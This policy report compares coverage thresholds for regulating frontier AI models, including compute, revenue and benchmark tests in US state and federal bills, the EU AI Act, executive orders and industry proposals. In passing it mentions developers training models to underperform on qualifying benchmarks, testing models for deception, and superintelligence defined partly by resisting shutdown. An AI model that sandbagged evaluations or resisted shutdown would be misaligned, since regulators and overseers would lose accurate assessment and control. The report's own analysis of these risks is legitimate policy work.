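# Private and Statutory Thresholds for Defining Regulated Frontier AI Models

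## What a coverage threshold does and who can set it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several governments impose duties on the companies that build them, or plan to, and each set of rules needs a coverage threshold, a test that determines which companies and models the rules apply to. It usually consists of a quantity and a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple decision rule: measure something, compare it with a fixed value, and apply heavier scrutiny to whoever is above it. US law has many such thresholds. A business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law, and a bank with $250 billion in assets gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

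A law that covers "frontier models" needs a test for which models qualify. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026 and pointed out that the list keeps changing as developers train better ones. Without a test, developers would have to guess whether the law covered them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, some companies would then comply with duties they do not have, others would accidentally fall short and face penalties, and the public would pay for more litigation and get weaker protection.

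Two developments made the question pressing in 2026. First, training compute, the measure legislatures had mostly relied on, stopped being a reliable indicator of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Second, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which any sensible threshold has to cover, began planning a standards body that could set one of its own.

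### Coverage, duties and restriction

A coverage threshold determines only which models frontier AI rules cover. People often confuse this with two other questions: what the developers of those models must do, and how dangerous a model must be before someone restricts it.

In November 2026, Australia's government announced that frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement contained no threshold for deciding which companies or models would be covered. Announcing the duties first is awkward because duties and thresholds are hard to judge separately. A badly placed threshold does little harm if companies only have to publish a document, but a great deal if they have to wait for permission.

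Whether a model should be restricted is a separate question from whether it is covered. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, some developers publish safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological or nuclear weapons. A model can far exceed a coverage threshold without coming near that level of danger. Its developer would then have reporting and testing duties but could release the model freely.

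### What a rule can measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a different measure, given in operations per second.

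Most of a language model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, a long first training run on a very large body of text. Post-training then includes fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Estimates of training compute have often counted only the final pre-training run, so two people can give different figures for the same model depending on what they count. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which many enhancements made after pre-training improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase.

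Distillation further complicates the count of training operations. A developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without most of its training compute. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide whether to include the stronger model's operations in the new model's total.

The main alternative to counting inputs is to test the finished model on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or questions that yields a score. A well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A threshold of 85% on MMLU would have identified a leading model in 2023, but it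 would have done little to distinguish the leading models from others in 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues sort the quantities a threshold could use into four groups, which differ in what they miss and in how early a developer can know whether a model is covered.

| What the test looks at | Example | When the developer can know | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company (an entity-based threshold) | Revenue or number of employees | Before training | Misses small developers of powerful models, such as DeepSeek |
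| The cost of making the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Needs frequent updating as algorithms become more efficient |
| The model (a benchmark threshold) | Score on a test of hacking skill | After training | Experts do not agree on which evaluations to trust |
| The model's reach | Number of business users | After release | Developers of open models may not have the figures |

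The timing of a threshold, shown in the timing column, limits which duties it can support. If a developer learns only after release that a model is covered, a duty about how to handle the model's training data comes too late.

### The target and the proxy

Rule-makers care about dangerous capability, such as whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. They can't measure that directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that tends to rise with it. Training compute is an especially indirect proxy. *Legal Considerations* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several such layers easily drift from their purpose.

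Figures that Kaplan released in December 2026 show an unusually clear case of drift in one proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training; lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories use it to set limits on their own progress. But reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet scored 127 and 149 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

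When a threshold's proxy does not match the danger it is meant to track, the rule either covers models or companies that do not pose the danger (over-inclusion) or misses some that do (under-inclusion). A threshold set on total company revenue, for instance, would cover a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. Any compute threshold aimed at large language models would miss MegaSyn, a small specialised model for designing drugs. When researchers set MegaSyn to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents.

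Moving the threshold usually reduces either over-inclusion or under-inclusion at the expense of the other. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously while a threshold cuts at a single point, so some mistakes near the line are unavoidable. Both they and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* would use compute, if at all, as a first filter, followed by closer examination of the models it catches. This works well against over-inclusion, since the examination can clear a harmless model without much burden, but it does much less about under-inclusion, because nobody examines the models the filter misses.

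### Four possible authors

A legislature can set a statutory threshold by writing the number into law. This process is slow, and a bill can fail at many stages. *Legal Considerations* argues that a statutory threshold has more democratic legitimacy than an agency's rule and is harder to overturn in court. The drawback is that only another statute can change the number when the technology changes.

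Legislatures can also delegate the task to an agency, often by enacting a broad definition and leaving the agency to supply and update the technical details. Agencies have more expertise and can act faster than legislatures, although in the United States the usual public notice and comment process takes from several months to several years. Agencies also face more legal risk than they used to. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. It lost because courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An agency that wants to define "frontier model" would now face much less legal risk with explicit authority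 from Congress than without it.

A president can set a coverage threshold without a new statute. President Biden set a compute threshold by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. Trump's own order of 2 June 2026, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process for benchmarking their cyber capabilities. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. A president can thus set a threshold within weeks, but the next president can remove it as quickly, and there may be little to enforce without a statute behind it.

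The fourth possible author is an industry body, which would write private eligibility criteria. The usual model is FINRA, a private self-regulatory organisation, funded by its industry, that makes and enforces rules for US brokers under government oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July 2026, which would choose its own benchmarks to decide which models are "Frontier-class", according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*. The government's role in such a body is unsettled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies first wanted federal oversight and turned to a body without it after a draft White House order stalled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June for a federal agency with statutory power to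 block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

An industry body could revise its benchmarks every quarter without waiting for a parliament or a comment period, and it would have engineers who understand them. But the companies whose models it classified would also fund it. This conflict of interest is serious even if everyone means well, because the choice of benchmark can determine which competitors have to pay for testing.

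### Stability, gaming and exclusion

Any proposed line, whoever its author, can be judged on three standards.

A stable threshold continues to cover the models its author intended, and developers can predict whether it will cover theirs. These goals conflict because frequent revision helps the threshold keep covering the intended models but makes it harder to plan around. Too little revision is worse, judging by US export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s, the controls defined these machines by the number of operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed. The Clinton administration raised the number repeatedly, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years, according to *Legal Considerations*. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to keep the power to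 replace the metric as well as the number.

Gaming a threshold means moving a model or company across it without changing the risk. For example, a developer might train its model to do badly on the qualifying benchmark while keeping the skill the benchmark was meant to detect, or find a creative way to count its operations. A developer that drops out of coverage by making its model less dangerous is not gaming the threshold. Gaming is harder if outsiders can check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and report that hardly anyone is likely to comply under such an arrangement. Companies can also have an incentive to be covered. Hassabis expects laboratories to want the "frontier" label for its prestige, and a company that wants the label may train for the test.

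Exclusion concerns the people and firms that a threshold puts at a disadvantage, whichever side of it they fall on. Some cannot afford to comply, since in-depth evaluations are expensive and a university group or start-up may have no budget for them. High compute thresholds mostly spare such groups, because only rich developers can afford large training runs. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the cost of GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million. Others may be shut out, for example if a private body gives only the developers of qualifying models a say in its rules, or if customers start to require its approval before they buy. Under-inclusion also puts a developer at a disadvantage when it has to comply and a rival with an equally dangerous model does not.

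## Thresholds written by governments

Most American legislation on frontier AI covers a model if the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. The laws differ mainly in how much a company must earn or spend before the heavier duties apply. The European Union chose a lower figure and lets developers contest it. The U.S. federal government's only current threshold has no published number.

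### How 10^26 spread

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It described these models partly as ones that performed well, or that a user could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon. The order directed the Commerce Department to set precise technical conditions for reporting. Until Commerce did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or with more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

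No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations at the time, so the threshold applied to models that developers had yet to build. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, then the best-known leading model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024, adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations before anyone had replaced it. The first version also covered any model likely to match the performance, on common benchmarks, of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. This clause would have continued to cover equally capable models as training became more efficient, but amendments removed it. The version the legislature passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions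 of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, partly because of its threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later still used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

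By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, but state and federal bills kept using its threshold. CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to the order, and the wording supports this, since many of them repeat the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 federal bill that applied to any system above 10^26 operations. Changing that definition would have required a joint resolution of Congress. Utah's HB 286 combined the 10^26 threshold with a revenue test of $500 million. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

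Because the legislatures copied the same number, a developer operating in several states has only one to track. But they left out the clauses around it. None of the three state laws described below has the separate 10^23 test for biological data, so none of them covers a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations, which would have been reportable in 2023.

### The European presumption

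The EU's AI Act of 2024 has two layers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers are the companies that place the models on the market. All of them must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, but the Act exempts many open-source models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These additional duties are the counterpart of American frontier AI law.

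Article 51 places a model in the upper layer if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The presumption is rebuttable, so the model is treated as covered unless its developer shows that it should not be.

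The procedure runs as follows:

- **Notification.** The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to notify before the run is over.
- **Rebuttal.** The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper layer.
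- **Designation.** The Commission can also place a model in the upper layer itself, including one below 10^25. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
- **Reassessment.** A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but no sooner than six months after the decision.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The list includes the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end-users. Of the four kinds of measure in the previous section, all appear in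 some form except company size, so a start-up and a multinational with the same model have the same status.

The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all and so belongs in the lower layer. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally qualifies if its training took more compute than this and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines describe 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. But a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much compute its training took, and a model below the threshold may qualify if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

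The European Commission's power to designate models addresses the objection Newsom raised against SB 1047. If a developer trains a dangerous model with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can bring it into the upper layer without new legislation. This makes the rules less predictable for developers, who cannot be sure that a model below the threshold will stay out of that layer.

### California, New York and Illinois

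Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Its definitions build on one another:

- A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer makes after the original training run.
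- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and submit to the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

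The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. But the compute test comes first, so a car maker with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. As passed, the act followed SB 1047 in requiring both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The act had no revenue test and exempted universities doing academic research.

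Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which enacted them in March 2026. The amendments brought the definitions close to California's, which use a threshold of 10^26 operations for a model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. A well-funded start-up that spent $150 million on one training run and earned almost nothing would have faced the full duties under the original text, but under the California approach it is a frontier developer with lighter duties. California's definition also has no clause for distilled models. The two states' laws still differ in some ways outside the definitions. CSIS notes that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadlines depend on the incident's severity.

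Illinois joined them with SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft from June defined "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" in largely the same way as all three states' measures. The Illinois bill was then awaiting the governor's signature. In July, a *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed SB 315 as a statute alongside the other two. The summary covers a federal bill that would override parts of all three.

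### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on 23 July 2026. Its definition of a frontier model is almost exactly California's. It covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. The bill sorts developers into three tiers.

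- A *frontier developer* has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and report critical safety incidents.
- A *large frontier developer* has, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. It must also publish and follow a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an independent audit every year.
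- A *very large frontier developer* has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed assessor that continually checks whether its safeguards are adequate.

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. The totals cover three years, so the "large" tier begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending a year. Spending includes money for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it, so a developer cannot lower its total by recording a training run as a long-term asset. A company's status depends on its totals on the first day of each month, so it can change during the year. An official at the Commerce Department could raise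 these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The bill's strongest power applies regardless of tier. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model if the Secretary finds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### What changed from the June draft

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It used the same compute threshold but had no spending test. A company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one.

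The July bill covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model, earned $40 million a year for three years and spent $2 billion on AI in that time. Under the June draft, it would have had no duties as a frontier developer because its annual revenue was below $50 million. Under the July bill, its revenue over the 36 months is $120 million, and it is a large frontier developer. This is a sensible correction because revenue is a poor measure of the danger of a model that a company has not yet started to sell.

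The change also loosens the rules for some companies. A business that earns $600 million a year, has trained one frontier model and has spent $800 million on AI over three years would have been "large" in June but is in the lowest tier in the July bill. A laboratory that spends $10 billion, sells nothing and has no affiliate with revenue is also in the lowest tier, because a company that fails the revenue test stays there however much it spends. If the spending test is meant to find developers of powerful models before they have customers, the additional requirement of $50 million in revenue is hard to justify.

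#### Three drafting problems

The text introduced in July has some faults that matter to anyone borrowing from it. Its definition of "affiliate" covers control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, omits a parent company that controls a developer directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control.

The House bill is also unclear about when a developer becomes covered. California's definition of a frontier developer includes one that "intends to use" enough compute. The House bill instead refers to a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer halfway through a very large run could argue that no such model exists yet.

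The cross-references also need correcting. The definition of "frontier developer" refers to "subsection (l)", but the definitions in that section are numbered. The drafters evidently meant paragraph 12, since *l* is the twelfth letter. A court would probably work this out, but a threshold should not depend on that.

#### Where the bills stand

As of early September, H.R. 9925 had seen no action since it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill's coverage tests measure only compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena wrote that it would set duties according to what a system can do. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to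 Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The definitions may still change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The text was still unpublished ten days later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse, so the July numbers are best treated as the starting point for a new bill.

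The Senate has produced less to compare. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Crowell & Moring's November survey of frontier safety proposals includes no such bill. It does include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. That act would define superintelligence by capabilities, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

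### Anthropic's proposal for the statutory line

Companies that expect regulation also propose thresholds for legislatures to adopt. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, recommends that federal rules apply to a developer that meets both of these tests:

- it develops AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP; and
- it either earns more than $500 million in annual AI-derived revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

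Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same figures in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

Anthropic has changed the thresholds it supports. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes the company's 2025 proposal, which would have covered companies with revenue of around $100 million, or with research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later that year, it called 10^26 an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. Its 2026 framework set a compute threshold a tenth of California's and a revenue threshold five times the one it had suggested in 2025. These thresholds cover models trained with less compute but exempt more small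 companies.

The lower compute figure makes sense because Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A law with California's threshold can apply to Anthropic, which has trained at least one larger model, but leave out many of the models it sells. Anthropic's company test also works better than the FRONTIER Act's in one respect, because a company can meet it through either revenue or spending. A laboratory with no income that spends $1.5 billion a year on research would therefore be covered in full. However, the proposal has no lower tier. A company that trains a model with 10^27 operations would have no duties if it earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research each year. The House bill would place the same company in the "large" tier after three such years.

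Anthropic is far above every financial threshold discussed here, so the numbers it proposes mainly affect which competitors would share its obligations. That interest is a reason to check the proposal carefully, though the tests are public and a legislator can change them.

In October Anthropic privately offered lawmakers a draft bill. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) also uses the framework's tests to explain the bill's scope. The bill's coverage clause is not public, so its numbers could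 differ from the framework's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### A classified threshold

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set a classified threshold based on cyber capability, not compute or money. The text the White House issued specifies no score or benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

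Designated models are eligible for a voluntary scheme. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Although participation is voluntary, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer cannot opt out of having the NSA assess and label its model, and that the government may or may not tell the developer the result. The label could also matter more than the order's wording suggests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that in the weeks after the order, the administration used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. After seeing this, other developers may not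 regard a request for access as optional.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that the framework exempts open-source models. If so, the threshold depends on how developers release a model as well as on its cyber capability.

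A government can publish its threshold and still keep the test questions secret to make the test harder to game. De Mooy proposes classifying the detailed tests but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export controls have long combined public limits on encryption strength and computer performance with classified methods of assessment.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would put a similar approach into a statute. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the bill defines a frontier model by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute, and can cover a system that combines several models. Developers would have to give the government access, but would not need its approval before release or have to fix any problems it found.

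### The definitions compared

In the table, "later training" means post-training. The company tests include affiliates where the instrument provides for it.

| Instrument | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
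| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in computing costs; separate test for fine-tuned versions | None | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk layer | Presumption above 10^25, open to rebuttal; Commission can designate models below it | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26, including later training | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year for the strictest duties | In force |
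| New York RAISE Act, original text | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in computing costs; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Replaced March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue for a large developer | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Largely matches California's test for a large developer | Passed in 2026 |
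| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Over 10^26, including later training | Over $50 million revenue in the previous year to be covered; over $500 million to be "large" | Superseded by H.R. 9925 on frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10^26, including later training | Over 36 months: "large" is over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending; "very large" is over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Introduced; revised text awaited |
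| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million annual AI-derived revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Company proposal |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Classified benchmark of cyber capability, set by the NSA director | None in the order | In effect; participation voluntary |

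## Criteria set by industry

AI companies have been writing their own eligibility criteria since 2023. An industry group used the earliest only to decide who could join. The newest could be used to determine which models companies may sell in the United States, or when a developer has to stop training a stronger model. Most of these criteria are based on what a model can do, whereas the statutory thresholds are based mainly on compute and money.

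### The Frontier Model Forum and the one-year rule

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their announcement, *Microsoft Anthropic Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large, versatile models more capable than "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition covers only unreleased models, because once a model is released, it is one of the existing models it would have to surpass.

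The Forum now uses a relative definition. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use a range of conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

Suppose model A was released in January 2025 and scores 100 on some agreed test, and model B was released in June 2025 and scores 120. In March 2026, only A has been in wide deployment for a year, so any model that scores above 100 is a frontier model. In June 2026, B joins the comparison group and the threshold rises to 120. A third model that scores 110 therefore stops being a frontier model in June, even though its developer has not changed it.

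Because the Forum's definition compares models with one another, nobody has to update a numerical threshold. The Forum also made the definition deliberately wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work. The definition makes sense for a membership organisation but is a worse fit for a safety law, because a model that could help a novice make a pathogen does not become less dangerous when its rivals improve. A legislature that borrowed the definition would have to decide whether a model stays covered once it has qualified.

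Applying the Frontier Model Forum's definition would also require naming the benchmarks, because its wording does not settle whether a model that leads on hacking tests but trails on everything else is a frontier model. The definition compares models only with those that are "widely deployed", so a model that a developer keeps for internal use can be a frontier model but does not raise the threshold for other developers' models.

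Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* lists the conditions for joining the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. An organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models as the Forum defined them, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) loosens the first condition, requiring evidence that a firm has the expertise and resources to develop *or* deploy frontier models at scale. No statute in the previous section tests a developer's commitment to safety. That commitment can't be measured with a benchmark, so the condition gives the Forum a good deal of discretion over who joins.

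*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for AI developers and applies it to general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". This is nearly the same as the Forum's test, since a model that matches the best model of a year ago is at most a year behind. But the Forum counts the year from wide deployment, and the audit definition has no such condition. If a developer finishes a record-breaking model in January and releases it in July, the Forum's threshold rises the following July. An auditor who counted unreleased models would raise the threshold six months earlier and cover fewer trailing developers.

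Brundage and colleagues also vary a developer's duties by how close it is to the frontier, whereas California sorts developers by revenue. They recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI generally. For the developers closest to the state of the art, they recommend a more demanding audit that has more access to confidential information and relies less on the company's word.

### Hassabis's "Frontier-class" models

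In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed using benchmark criteria to control access to a market. The scheme that Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, sets out would work roughly like this:

1. The United States establishes a standards body on the model of FINRA, under federal oversight. Industry provides most of the money. The board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
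2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the thresholds a model has to meet on them. A model that meets them is "Frontier-class".
3. The model's developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body encourages it to publish technical details of its models, keep its systems secure, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.
4. Frontier Labs voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
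5. The body updates these evaluations regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replaces benchmarks that have become too easy. It consults the labs on the early tests, but later writes secret ones of its own so that developers cannot train for them.
6. Once the review has proved reliable, it becomes compulsory. A Frontier-class model then has to pass before its developer can deploy it in the US market.

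The rules could apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer releases the weights. Models below the threshold would be exempt, and Hassabis gives start-ups and universities as examples of who would benefit. But the exemption depends on the model, and the scheme has no revenue test, so a start-up that built a Frontier-class model would become a Frontier Lab.

The scheme uses one set of tests to determine whether a model is covered and another to determine whether a covered model is safe enough to release. Hassabis suggests updating the safety evaluations quarterly but says only that the body would update the coverage benchmarks "regularly". New safety tests change what a Frontier Lab has to do, whereas new coverage benchmarks change which companies count as Frontier Labs.

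#### The case for it

Speed is probably the best argument for the proposal. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, as MMLU did, and the body could replace them without a new statute or a public comment period.

Hassabis also argues that the body would need substantial funding to attract world-class technical staff and pay for the computing for large-scale tests. Industry money creates a conflict of interest, but a regulator without enough engineers would struggle to choose good benchmarks or notice when they stopped working.

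The proposal also measures capability more directly than a compute threshold does. It could cover a powerful model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and exclude a weaker one that took more. This would address part of Governor Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, provided the body chose benchmarks on which a small, specialised model could qualify.

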